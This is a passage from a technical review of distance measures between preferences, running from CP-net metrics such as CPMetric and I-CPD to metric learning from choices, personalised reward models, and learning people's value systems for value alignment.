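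Computing the labels takes the most time. In the 2018 tests, one exact distance at nine features took about 33 seconds to compute, so 404,550 of them would take about five months. Even if the network ran instantly, it would have to replace almost 500 million runs of O-CPD or I-CPD to save as much time as the labels would take to compute.

### Lower average error, and much faster

The table compares I-CPD with the version of CPMetric that used the Siamese autoencoder. The error is the average absolute difference between the estimated and exact distances. The last two columns show how often each method correctly identified which of two CP-nets was closer to a third.

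| Features | Error, CPMetric | Error, I-CPD | Closer net found, CPMetric | Closer net found, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 85.1% | 89.9% |

CPMetric had a lower error than I-CPD at every CP-net size. But its advantage shrank as CP-nets got larger, because its error stayed about the same from four features upwards while I-CPD's fell. CPMetric's error was less than half of I-CPD's at four features and about a third lower at seven.

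CPMetric was also faster than I-CPD. With seven features, it took 0.138 milliseconds to compare two CP-nets with a third, while I-CPD took 4.65 milliseconds. This makes no difference to a system that checks one driver's preferences before a journey, but it cuts the time for a million such comparisons from about 78 minutes to just over two.

Loreggia and colleagues take the slow growth in running time as a sign that CPMetric could handle larger CP-nets. This seems optimistic, because the preference matrix more than doubles in size with every added feature. I-CPD's running time, by contrast, grows in proportion to the length of the CP-net's description, which can stay short if each feature depends on only a few others.

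The results for the ten intervals are weaker than the text of the paper suggests. Loreggia and colleagues write that the F-score, a measure of correct classification where 1 is perfect, is above 0.7 for all sizes, but in their table it is between 0.65 and 0.69 at seven features, the largest size they tested, depending on the version of CPMetric. That is still far better than random guessing, which they estimate would score about 0.19. They also write that autoencoders always improve performance, but at seven features the version without one did best by a very small margin. It was off by 0.326 intervals on average, compared with 0.334 for I-CPD. The version with two separate autoencoders was less accurate than I-CPD, with an average error of 0.383 intervals, and the other versions were only slightly more accurate than I-CPD.

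Cohen's kappa, another measure in the same table, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For the version with the Siamese autoencoder, it fell from 0.68 at four features to 0.55 at seven, a larger drop than in the F-score. If the F-score is roughly the share of correct answers, as Loreggia and colleagues treat it, the two measures imply that chance would pick the right interval about 20% of the time at four features and 30% at seven. The distances between random CP-nets seem to get closer together as the number of features grows, which would make an error of 0.025 matter more.

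### Choosing the closer of two CP-nets

For value alignment, Loreggia and colleagues consider it more important to know which of two CP-nets is closer to a third than to know the exact distances. For example, a system might need to decide whether a plan is closer to the user's preferences or to a set of ethical constraints. They tested this kind of comparison on 1,000 random triples of CP-nets for each size, and I-CPD beat every version of CPMetric at every size.

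With seven features, CPMetric chose the wrong CP-net about 15% of the time and I-CPD about 10%. Some of these mistakes may be harmless because the two candidates were almost equally far from the third CP-net, but the paper doesn't report how much the distances differed.

The paper also describes these results too favourably. It reports accuracy above 85% for all the networks, although two of the three versions fell slightly below that at seven features. It calls the trend in accuracy flat in one paragraph and negative in another. It also says that CPMetric and I-CPD lose accuracy at about the same rate, but between four and seven features the CPMetric version in the table lost 6.7 percentage points and I-CPD lost 3.0.

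Loreggia and colleagues suspect that the method with the smaller errors makes more mistakes because of the direction of its errors. Suppose the exact distances from A to B and from A to C are 0.40 and 0.44. A method that always underestimates by 0.04 gives 0.36 and 0.40, and correctly chooses B as closer. A method whose errors are only 0.025 but vary randomly in direction might give 0.425 and 0.415, and wrongly choose C.

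If this explanation is right, it also makes CPMetric's lower average error less impressive, because errors that mostly go in one direction are easy to correct. One could measure how far off I-CPD is on the training pairs and adjust its estimates accordingly, which might remove much of CPMetric's lead. Loreggia and colleagues compared a network trained on hundreds of thousands of exact distances with a formula that used none of them. They suggest training the network with a different objective, and an obvious one would be to reward it for ordering triples correctly.

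### Too few examples of small distances

The distances between random CP-nets form a bell-shaped curve, with most pairs near the middle of the scale and very few almost identical or almost opposite. A check against an ethical ordering depends mostly on the small distances, because it has to distinguish people whose preferences are close to that ordering from those somewhat further away. The average error over random pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well CPMetric would do this.

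In a small experiment, Loreggia and colleagues balanced the training and test data by leaving out pairs from the crowded intervals. The average error rose from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals at three features and from 0.25 to 0.50 at four. This could be because the network had less data to learn from, or because rare distances, on which it does badly, made up more of the test. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that CPMetric's good results depend on having the extra pairs from the crowded intervals. The researchers don't report I-CPD's error on the balanced data, so CPMetric may not have been more accurate than I-CPD there.

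A network trained mainly on medium distances may also produce estimates that are too close to the middle. It would then overestimate the distance for people who are close to the ethical ordering and underestimate it for people who are far away. Underestimating is the dangerous error for a safety check. Reporting errors separately for small, medium and large distances would show whether this happens, but the published results give only overall averages.

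One remedy would be to change a few rows of a CP-net, which usually produces a close neighbour. Loreggia and colleagues expect that adding artificial examples would help, but worry that choosing where to add them would introduce subjective assumptions. Drawing CP-nets uniformly at random is also an assumption, and probably a worse one, because people who live in the same society presumably agree with each other, and with its rules, more often than random CP-nets do.

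### Is the output still a metric?

Despite its name, CPMetric may not compute a metric. Loreggia and colleagues train it to approximate one, but nothing in the training they describe guarantees that its outputs meet the conditions for a metric.

The estimated distance may not be symmetric, because the fully connected layers receive the encoding of one CP-net followed by the encoding of the other, and swapping them can change the output. If the training data contained every pair in both orders, the two estimates will usually be close. To make them equal, a user could run the network in both orders and average the results, which doubles the computation.

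The network may also estimate a nonzero distance from a CP-net to itself. With seven features, random generation almost never produces the same CP-net twice, so unless Loreggia and colleagues deliberately paired CP-nets with themselves, the training data included no distances of zero. This is easy to fix by checking whether the two CP-nets are identical before running the network.

The triangle inequality is harder to restore. If no estimate is off by more than e, the estimated direct distance between two CP-nets can exceed the estimated distance through a third by at most 3e, because each of the three estimates can contribute an error of up to e. But Loreggia and colleagues report only average errors, and some individual errors could be much larger than an average of 0.025.

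The version that outputs intervals can violate the triangle inequality even when all its answers are correct. Suppose A and C are each 0.08 from B and 0.16 from each other. Taking the midpoint of each interval gives an estimated distance of 0.15 from A to C, but only 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 through B.

A different output layer would avoid most of these problems. According to *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020), the usual approach is to have a Siamese network encode each object as a point and output the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two points. Whatever the encoder learns, this distance is symmetric, is zero from an object to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. It fails to be a metric only if the encoder puts two different objects at the same point, which makes the distance between them zero. Straight-line distances can't reproduce every metric, so the paper proposes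 more flexible networks that still guarantee the triangle inequality.

For CP-nets, a simpler network could output the sum of the absolute differences between its two encodings. This distance would be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality by design. It would also have the same form as the Kendall count before it is scaled to between 0 and 1. A person's preferences can be written as a list with one number for each pair of outcomes, which is +½ if they prefer the first, −½ if they prefer the second and 0 if the two are incomparable. With a penalty of p = 0.5 for missing comparisons, the Kendall count for two people is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. Loreggia and colleagues didn't test a network of this kind.

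A separate algorithm can also repair the distances afterwards. The network in *Graph Neural Distance Metric Learning with Graph-Bert* (2020) satisfies the other conditions by design, and an algorithm then finds and corrects violations of the triangle inequality in the table of learned distances. This suits a fixed collection of objects better than a growing one, because each new object adds many triangles to check. A thousand people form about 166 million triangles, and one more person adds about half a million.

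### Simpler measures have replaced it

Nobody appears to have replicated CPMetric, built a successor or used it in an application between 2020 and 2026. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, cite it in one sentence as one of the few uses of preference learning for value alignment, but their method learns from comparisons that people make. Research on CP-nets themselves has continued. For example, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) adds variables for the scenario and for people's evaluations of it, to model human moral judgements.

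Researchers who needed to compare CP-nets have since used simpler measures. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023) looks for a CP-net that represents a group's consensus. It measures disagreement between two CP-nets by counting the swaps (pairs of outcomes that differ in only one feature) that they order differently, which avoids searching for chains of worsening flips.

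Alkhiri and Mouhoub's similarity measure uses the same kind of count. The count can be made from CPMetric's preference matrix, where each cell records the order of one swap, but a program can also count swaps from the original tables without writing out the matrix. Alkhiri and Mouhoub's timing experiments included CP-nets with 50 features, for which the matrix would have about 28 quadrillion cells.

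The share of swaps that two CP-nets order differently is a metric, and it requires no training. It equals the exact Kendall distance in all three comparisons between the diners in the previous section, but this is a coincidence of small examples. In Wicker's chain of three features, reversing the first feature's table gives a Kendall count of 15 and reversing the third's gives 5, but each reversal changes 4 of the 12 swaps, because counting swaps gives every feature the same weight. Neither weighting comes from what people care about, so it is hard to justify computing hundreds of thousands of exact distances just to imitate Kendall's.

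## Learning a distance from people's choices

To get weights that reflect what people care about, a program can fit them either to judgements of nearness or to choices between options.

### Fitting a distance to judgements of nearness

Schultz and Joachims (2003), in *Learning a Distance Metric from Relative Comparisons*, showed how to fit a distance to triplet judgements ("A is closer to B than to C"). Search engines collect similar data as a by-product of users' clicks. If someone clicks on two results and skips a third, the two clicked pages are probably more like each other than like the skipped one.

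In the simplest version of the method, each feature has one weight, which can't be negative, and the squared distance between x and y is

d²(x, y) = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …

For each judgement that A is closer to B than to C, d²(A, C) should exceed d²(A, B) by a margin of at least 1. The loss is the amount by which it falls short:

loss = max(0, 1 − [d²(A, C) − d²(A, B)])

The program then looks for the weights that minimise

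½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + λ × (the sum of all losses),

where λ sets how much the losses count against the size of the weights. This problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

The three drives from the first section illustrate the loss. Somebody judged drive X closer to Y, which arrives 10 minutes later, than to Z, which is 20 km/h faster. If w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ is the weight on delay, then d²(X, Y) is 100w₂ and d²(X, Z) is 400w₁.

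| w₁ | w₂ | d²(X, Z) − d²(X, Y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 2 |

The weights in the second row satisfy the judgement, but by less than the margin, so their loss is still above zero. Without a margin, setting all the weights to zero would make every loss zero.

Schultz and Joachims penalised large weights to keep the learned distance close to the ordinary, unweighted one, but with very few judgements the penalty can move it further away. If the judgement about X, Y and Z is the only one, and λ is 1 as in their experiments, the best weights are w₁ = 0.0025 and w₂ = 0. Two drives that differ only in delay are then at distance zero, so the result isn't a metric. Delay gets a positive weight only with further judgements in which it makes the difference.

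They tested the method on 4,183 university web pages, with one feature for each of 63,949 words. They learned three distances from these pages. The first put pages from the same university close together, and the second put pages on the same topic close together. The third also grouped pages by topic, but put staff pages nearer to student pages than to the rest. On new triplets, the learned distances were correct 98%, 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 81%, 62% and 63% for the best fixed distances.

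The same objects can therefore have several good distances, depending on what the person answering has in mind. However, Schultz and Joachims generated the triplets from labels on the pages, so their experiment, like CPMetric's, shows only that the method can recover a known rule. Accuracy for the third distance levelled off only after about 150,000 triplets, far more than a panel of volunteers would answer.

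### Judgements about preferences are missing

A researcher could learn a distance between preferences in this way by showing people three rankings, or descriptions of three people's values, and asking which two are closest. No study of preference distances seems to have done this, though psychologists may have collected such judgements for other purposes. People have answered triplet questions about images and web pages. A later section covers work that learns fairness metrics from people.

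People's answers about rankings would help to decide between distance formulas that disagree. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) compares the preferences of three people, Xaviera, Yvette and Zelda. Yvette's preferences are closer to Xaviera's than Zelda's are under the Euclidean distance and another distance based on probabilities, but Yvette's and Zelda's are equally close to Xaviera's under Spearman's footrule. The paper leaves open which measure to use. Similarly, *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) bases its case for weighting Kendall's distance towards the top of a ranking on what "would appear reasonable".

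The nearest thing to data on closeness between people's values comes from a simulation. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), researchers gave language model agents different values, let them talk, and had them rate how much they trusted each other and how close they felt. Agents with more similar values gave each other higher ratings. This may only show that the model learned from its training text that similar people get along. Trust also differs from similarity, since people can trust a doctor whose values they don't share.

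### A choice as a comparison of two distances

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal point model in *Psychological Scaling without a Unit of Measurement* (1950). In this model, each person has an ideal point u, and choosing option x over option x′ shows that x is closer to u than x′ is. A choice is therefore a triplet judgement in which u is unknown. Researchers have to estimate u as well as the distance, but they can use existing data, such as purchases and votes.

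Most work on the model assumed ordinary Euclidean distance. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, point out two problems with this. It makes all features equally important, and it doesn't let them interact. For example, somebody who likes canvas shoes at $50 may want leather if the price is $200. They used a Mahalanobis distance instead, which for points x and y is

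d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)].

Here M is a symmetric table of numbers with one row and one column per feature. With two features, if two points differ by a in the first and b in the second, the squared distance between them is m₁₁a² + 2m₁₂ab + m₂₂b². m₁₁ and m₂₂ set how much each feature counts, and m₁₂ lets a difference in one feature offset or add to a difference in the other. For this distance to be a metric, M must be positive definite, meaning the squared distance between two different points is always above zero.

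Neither M nor u is known, and the formula for the distance multiplies them together, which looks as if it would make them hard to estimate. It turns out that a choice depends on them in a simpler way. The squared distance from an option x to the ideal point is

d²(x, u) = xᵀMx − 2uᵀMx + uᵀMu.

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels when one subtracts the squared distance of the other option, x′:

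d²(x, u) − d²(x′, u) = xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ − 2uᵀM(x − x′).

Now define v = −2Mu. The right-hand side becomes

xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + vᵀ(x − x′).

The person prefers x if this is negative. Since x and x′ are known, the expression is linear in the unknown entries of M and v, so fitting them to choices with a margin loss is a convex problem, as it was for triplets. The ideal point is then u = −½M⁻¹v. This requires M to be invertible, which a positive definite M always is. If M gives a direction zero weight, the choices contain no information about where the ideal point lies in that direction.

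The value of M can change which people count as similar. Suppose three people have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5).

| Distance | From the first person to the second | From the first person to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1.5 |
| M = diag(4, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |

Here diag(4, 1) is the table with m₁₁ = 4, m₂₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it doubles distances along the first feature. The first person is closest to the second under the Euclidean distance and closest to the third under the diag(4, 1) distance. If there are options at (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), and we already know that the first person's ideal point is (0, 0), their choice between the two options shows which distance is right.

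### How many answers are enough?

Without that knowledge, a preference for (0, 1.5) could mean either that the first feature matters more or that the person's ideal point is nearer to (0, 1.5). Telling these apart takes more answers.

In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) worked out the minimum number of questions for an idealised case in which people report exactly how much closer one option is than another. With d features, M has d(d + 1)/2 independent numbers and each ideal point has d. A single person must therefore answer at least d(d + 1)/2 + d questions, which is 65 for ten features. If K people share M but have different ideal points, they can split the questions needed to determine M, and each needs to answer only d + (d(d + 1)/2)/K questions on average. With ten features and 55 people, that is 11 questions each, and there must be at least 66 different options.

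Real answers show only which option someone prefers, and people are sometimes inconsistent. Canal and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed per person for good predictions still grows roughly as d + d²/K. If only a few combinations of features affect people's choices, fewer answers are enough.

Each person still has to answer d questions to locate their own ideal point, however many people take part. This is a problem for AI systems, which often describe a text or an image with hundreds of numbers. If a system uses 768 numbers, each person would have to answer more than 768 questions.

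*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that, for almost any set of options, no crowd is big enough to determine M if each person answers fewer questions than that. If nobody answers more than d questions, every possible M fits the answers perfectly, even with infinitely many people and exact answers.

An example with two features shows why. Ann's ideal point is (0, 0), and her distance uses M = diag(4, 1). Bob's ideal point is (−1.5, 0), and his distance is Euclidean. Both compare (1, 0) with (0, 1.5), then (1, 0) with (0, 0).

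| Squared distance from the ideal point to | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 6.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2.25 |

Ann and Bob both report that (0, 1.5) is closer than (1, 0) by 1.75, and that (0, 0) is closer than (1, 0) by 4. Nobody could tell from these answers that they have different ideal points and different distances. In general, each answer gives one linear equation. For any guess at M, some choice of the d unknown numbers in v fits d answers, so it takes at least one more answer to rule the guess out. Adding people with d answers each doesn't help, because each new person adds d unknowns.

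The result has an exception, which Wang and colleagues use to make the method work. Suppose the options (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) lie on one line, and Ann compares each outer option with the middle one. At a point (t, 0), the part of her squared distance that depends on t is m₁₁t² + v₁t. Both times, she reports that the middle option is closer by 4 in squared distance, so m₁₁ + v₁ = 4 and m₁₁ − v₁ = 4. Her two answers therefore give m₁₁ = 4. Bob would have reported that (−1, 0) is closer than (0, 0) by 2.

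The same method works when the options lie in any r-dimensional part of the space. If enough people each give r + 1 exact answers, their answers determine how M measures distances within that part, even if their ideal points lie outside it. Different groups can answer questions about different parts, and a program then combines the results into one M. If each part is a line, the program needs at least d(d + 1)/2 of them. With two features, that means three lines, for example one along each feature and one diagonal.

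Wang and colleagues suggest that categories of items could form such parts. In simulations with ten features and 80 lines, their method recovered M well even when each simulated person answered only two yes-or-no questions. All their data were synthetic, and real options may not fall into such neat groups. In one simulation they moved the options off the lines, and the method still recovered M well when the moves were small.

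### What fitted distances found in real choices

Xu and Davenport tried their method on graduate admissions at Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, treating the admissions process as if it were a single person. Of the 100 applicants they used, about a third had received a fellowship, a third an ordinary offer and a third a rejection. They assumed that the school preferred each group to the next, which gave 3,333 comparisons. The features were the applicants' grades, their recommendation letters and three scores from the GRE, a standardised test.

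The fitted ideal applicant had a grade average of 4.06 on a scale that ends at 4.0, but only 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the test. An admissions committee is unlikely to prefer a lower quantitative score. Xu and Davenport explain that committees consider much that wasn't in the data, and that many rejected applicants had better test scores than some who received fellowships. The ideal point was fitted to this pattern. Two committees with identical standards could have different fitted ideal points if their applicants differed, so the distance between those points can reflect a difference in the data rather than in the preferences.

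The method did better at predicting choices. For another 88 applicants, whom the school had scored from 1 to 10, it used less than a fifth of the comparisons to identify more than 90% of the top 17 and of the top 22.

Canal and colleagues could check whether people share one M because they had data from many people. The data came from an earlier study in which 48 people chose between all pairs of 37 colours. Each colour had three features from the CIELAB colour space: lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. CIELAB's designers wanted colours that are equally far apart in it to look equally different.

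A fitted M predicted the choices much better than the Euclidean distance in this space did, and it gave lightness by far the most weight. So the distance that explains which colours people like differs from the one that describes how similar the colours look to them. This weakens the argument that people can share M because they mostly agree about how similar things are. They may agree about similarity and still give the features different weights when they choose.

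The results also suggest that the weights differ from person to person. A separate M for each person predicted better when each had given many answers, but a shared M did slightly better with fewer than 20 answers per person. A shared M is therefore a useful approximation when data are scarce, but with only three features, a separate M soon becomes practical as answers accumulate.

### Differing preferences over AI outputs

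Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and use the choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer. The standard version gives each answer the same score for everyone and treats disagreement as noise. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal point model to represent differences in people's preferences.

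PAL starts from the numbers an existing AI model uses to represent a prompt and an answer. A small network converts these into points in a new space, where PAL measures ordinary Euclidean distance. The network replaces M and can also bend the space. PAL learns a few prototypes and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of them, so it doesn't have to learn a separate ideal point for everybody. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so with five prototypes a new person has only four free weights. PAL can estimate these from a small number of choices while leaving everything else unchanged. In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and PAL compares directions instead of distances.

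Chen and colleagues first tested PAL on artificial disagreements. In one experiment, they simulated people who each had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed only with statements that matched it. PAL's accuracy approached 100% when it had as many prototypes as there were interests and enough answers from each person. In another experiment, they simulated two groups with different tastes by applying colour filters to images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images. With the strongest filters, PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single preference.

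The advantage disappeared on real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PAL predicted 59.3% of them with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. A personalised model from other researchers, built on a far larger network, reached 61.7%. On unaltered images from Pick-a-Pic, PAL did about as well as a reward model that took much more compute to train, but this isn't evidence that PAL captures differences between people.

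Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the data. The people who compared the summaries followed strict instructions, and the project kept only those who usually agreed with the researchers. In Pick-a-Pic's training data, more than one person judged 12,487 of the pairs, and they disagreed on 701 of these, or about 6%. In the test data, people who judged the same pair never disagreed. A model can't score better by telling people apart if they all give the same answers in the test. This explanation is fair, but it leaves PAL's main claim untested on disagreements that Chen and colleagues didn't create themselves.

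The prototypes also limit how far apart two people can be. A weighted average of the prototypes always lies between them, so PAL places somebody with very unusual preferences at the edge of that region, closer to everybody else than they really are. This probably does little harm to average accuracy, but it is a serious fault in a distance meant to detect people with extreme preferences.

More recent personalised reward models, such as LoRe (2025), also use a few shared components, but no ideal points. Each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of several shared reward functions. Choices alone don't determine the distance between two people's weights, so this distance is not a reliable measure of how far apart their preferences are. For example, if three people have the weights (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2.5), the first is 1 away from the second and 1.5 away from the third. Halving the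 first reward function and doubling everybody's first weight leaves all scores and predictions the same, but the first person is now 2 away from the second and still 1.5 away from the third. Unless something else fixes the size of the reward functions, choices don't even determine who is closest to whom.

### From distances between options to distances between people

The ideal point model avoids this problem when the features are known, because the same M measures distances between options and people. If somebody halves a feature's values, M changes to compensate. But the model is still learned from choices between options, so the distance it gives between two people can differ a great deal from how much they disagree.

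The points equally far from any two options form a boundary, and each person prefers the option on their side of it. The Kendall count for two people is therefore the number of pairs of options whose boundary separates their ideal points.

Suppose drivers rank four cruising speeds, 90, 100, 110 and 120 km/h, by how close each is to their ideal speed. Two drivers with ideals of 104 and 106 km/h are only 2 km/h apart, but they disagree on two of the six pairs of speeds, because 105 is the midpoint of both 100 and 110 and of 90 and 120. Two drivers with ideals of 130 and 200 km/h are 70 km/h apart but rank all four speeds identically.

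Which number is relevant depends on whether new options can appear. If the car can only go at these four speeds, the drivers whose ideal speeds are 130 and 200 want the same thing. If somebody builds a faster car, they will want different speeds, and the distance between their ideal points would have predicted this. But consistent choices among the four speeds could never have shown that one driver's ideal was 200 and the other's 130. The distance is most useful for new options, where the evidence for it is also weakest. When the list of options is fixed, it is safer to use the model to predict both people's rankings and then count the disagreements, giving more weight to serious ones.

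Choices also contain no information about features in which the options don't differ. If all the cars in a data set have the same safety rating, a buyer who cares only about safety and a buyer who is indifferent to it can make identical choices. Wang and colleagues prove that when a person's ideal point lies outside the part of the space that the options cover, a "phantom" ideal point inside that part would produce exactly the same choices. Learning M therefore doesn't require the true ideal points, but comparing people does, since two people with the same phantom point may be far apart in something that nobody asked them about.

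Another difficulty is that people may not share M, as the colour data suggest. Suppose one person has an ideal point at (0, 0) and uses M = diag(4, 1), while another has an ideal point at (1, 0) and uses the Euclidean distance. The first would put the distance between them at 2 and the second at 1. The distance is no longer symmetric, so it isn't a metric, and averaging the two numbers would hide that the two people disagree about how important their difference is.

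None of these studies checked the distances between people directly. They measured how well a model predicts choices or, in simulations, how closely it recovers the M and ideal points that generated the data. A direct test would estimate the ideal points of a group of people from their choices, describe some of these people's preferences to others, and ask them whose preferences are most alike. If the answers didn't match the fitted distances, a model could predict purchases very well and still be poor at measuring how similar two people's preferences are.

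### Choices don't supply a unit

Even perfect data on choices can't determine the scale of the distances. Xu and Davenport point out that multiplying M by a positive constant changes no choice, because it multiplies all squared distances by the same number. The ideal points don't move either, since v is multiplied by the same constant as M and the constants cancel in u = −½M⁻¹v. In the earlier example, choices can therefore establish that the first person's distances to the third and second people are in the ratio 1.5 to 2, but not that they are 1.5 and 2.

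This matters once somebody sets a limit on distance. Suppose the first person's ideal point is the reference point, and a system accepts anyone within 1.8 of it. With M = diag(4, 1), the third person is at a distance of 1.5, so the system accepts them. Using M = diag(8, 2) predicts exactly the same choices but puts the third person at 2.1, so the system rejects them.

Software always returns a definite number because something other than the choices sets the scale. In a margin loss, the margin of 1 and the penalty or limit on large weights set it together. Changing the margin to 10 could make the distances about three times as large.

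Canal and colleagues describe a less arbitrary way, which assumes a particular link between distance and inconsistency. People hesitate between options that are almost equally good, and rarely make a mistake when one is much better. In one common version of this assumption, a person picks the closer option 73% of the time if the squared distances differ by 1, and 98% of the time if they differ by 4. If the assumption is right, the scale of M can be inferred from how often answers are inconsistent, and Canal and colleagues prove that both M and v can then be recovered from enough answers.

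The unit then depends on how carefully people answer. Suppose two groups have the same ideal points and weigh the features in the same way, but one answers carefully enough to be as consistent about a difference of 1 as the other is about a difference of 4. A program that makes the same assumption for both will fit an M four times as large to the careful group, which doubles every distance within that group. The careful group would seem to disagree more only because its members made fewer mistakes.

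Wang and colleagues' method depends even more on people's inconsistency when the options lie on separate lines, as in their simulations. A perfectly consistent person picks whichever of two options on a line is on the same side of the midpoint as their (phantom) ideal point, and stretching the line doesn't change the choice. Yes-or-no answers from such people contain no information about how much to stretch each line, so they can't even show which features matter more. In the simulations, that information came from the randomness in the answers.

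If only the overall scale is missing, a system can use ratios, which don't need a unit. For example, it could divide a person's distance from a reference point by the average distance for a group of volunteers whose preferences everybody considers acceptable. Multiplying M by a constant doesn't change this ratio. Somebody still has to choose the volunteers, and the data on what people prefer can't determine that choice.

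## Distances between the values behind the choices

Two people can make the same choice for opposite reasons. Suppose Maya and Tom can each take a self-driving car or drive themselves. Maya gives safety a weight of 0.7 and freedom 0.3. She thinks the self-driving car is safer but driving herself gives her more freedom. Tom gives safety 0.3 and freedom 0.7. He feels safer driving himself, but the self-driving car leaves him free to read or sleep. If an option scores 1 on the value it serves and 0 on the other, the self-driving car totals 0.7 for each of them and driving totals 0.3, so both take the self-driving car.

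A person's weights are their value system, and their views on how well each option serves each value are their value grounding. Two people can therefore be close or far apart in three ways:

- The distance between their choices is the Kendall distance between their rankings of the options.
- The distance between their value systems is the difference between their weights. With two values whose weights add up to 1, the difference in the weight on safety is enough.
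- The distance between their groundings is the share of questions such as "which option is safer?" that they answer differently.

A third traveller, Priya, has Maya's weights and Tom's opinions, so she drives herself.

| Pair | Choices | Value systems | Groundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and Tom | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Maya and Priya | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tom and Priya | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Maya and Priya disagree about which option is safe, and accident statistics might settle that. Tom and Priya agree about which option is safe but have different priorities, which statistics can't change.

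A method that uses only Maya's and Tom's choices between these two options would treat them as identical, but they would react differently to news and to new options. A report that self-driving cars crash more often than human drivers could change Maya's choice but not Tom's, because he already believes it. Now suppose both think a train scores 1 on safety and 0.2 on freedom. Maya would take it, since 0.76 is more than 0.7, but Tom would give it only 0.44.

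The train distinguishes Maya from Tom, but some pairs of people make the same choices whatever the options. Leo has Tom's weights, but his safety scores are always 7/3 of Maya's and his freedom scores 3/7 of hers, so his total for any journey is the same as hers. They also agree about which of any two journeys is safer and which is freer. So even if researchers ask about each value separately, the answers don't determine the weights unless people score the options on a common scale.

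### Learning groundings and value systems together

A group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has developed several methods for learning both parts. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of named values and learn what each value means in a particular setting and how much each person cares about it.

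They study decisions that take many steps, such as a car journey. A trajectory is one sequence of situations and actions. Each action earns a separate reward for each value, and the total for a value shows how well the trajectory serves it. These totals make up the grounding. A person's value system is a set of weights that add up to 1, and the person prefers trajectories with a higher weighted total.

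Methods for learning people's rewards use demonstrations and comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations, assumes that people act optimally according to some unknown reward and looks for a reward that would make their behaviour optimal. Many rewards always fit. For example, if every action earns zero, all behaviour is optimal. Algorithms therefore need extra criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit.

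In preference-based reinforcement learning, people say which of two trajectories they prefer. These comparisons are better suited than demonstrations to learning distances between people's values, because a demonstration shows what someone considers best but may reveal little about how they would rank two poor options.

The group tested these methods on simulations of a fire and of a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The values are correlated on the road network, which makes value systems harder to learn. If the fastest route is nearly always the safest too, it is hard to tell from a driver's routes whether speed or safety matters more to them.

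### Grouping a society by its value systems

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) extends the approach to many people at once. The method assumes that the members of a society nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much they care about it. It therefore learns one grounding for everybody and a small number of value systems, and assigns each person to one of these systems.

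Each person compares pairs of trajectories and reports which one they prefer overall and which one serves each value better. The method measures disagreement by discordance, the share of pairs that two orderings rank differently. This is close to Kendall's count, except that it covers only the pairs in the data. Three quantities build on it:

- Coherence is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared grounding and people's own answers about each value.
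- Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between people's overall preferences and those of their group.
- Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar groups.

The method looks for the grounding with the highest coherence. Using that grounding, it then looks for the groups and weights that minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

To find the groups, it repeatedly moves each person to the group whose value system best predicts their preferences, then adjusts the weights and the neural networks that calculate the rewards. It also trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that can follow each group's weights. It periodically has randomly selected people compare trajectories that this policy produced, so that the rewards stay accurate for the behaviour the system would show.

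Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated societies, with ten runs each. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against "proximity", which means saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car tries to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort). The table compares the new method with PbMORL, an existing method that learns rewards from comparisons. PbMORL doesn't group people, so the researchers added a grouping step to it.

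| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15, with 5 value systems | 28, with 14 value systems |
| Groups found by the new method | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness, new method | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness, PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Coherence for each value, new method | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 |
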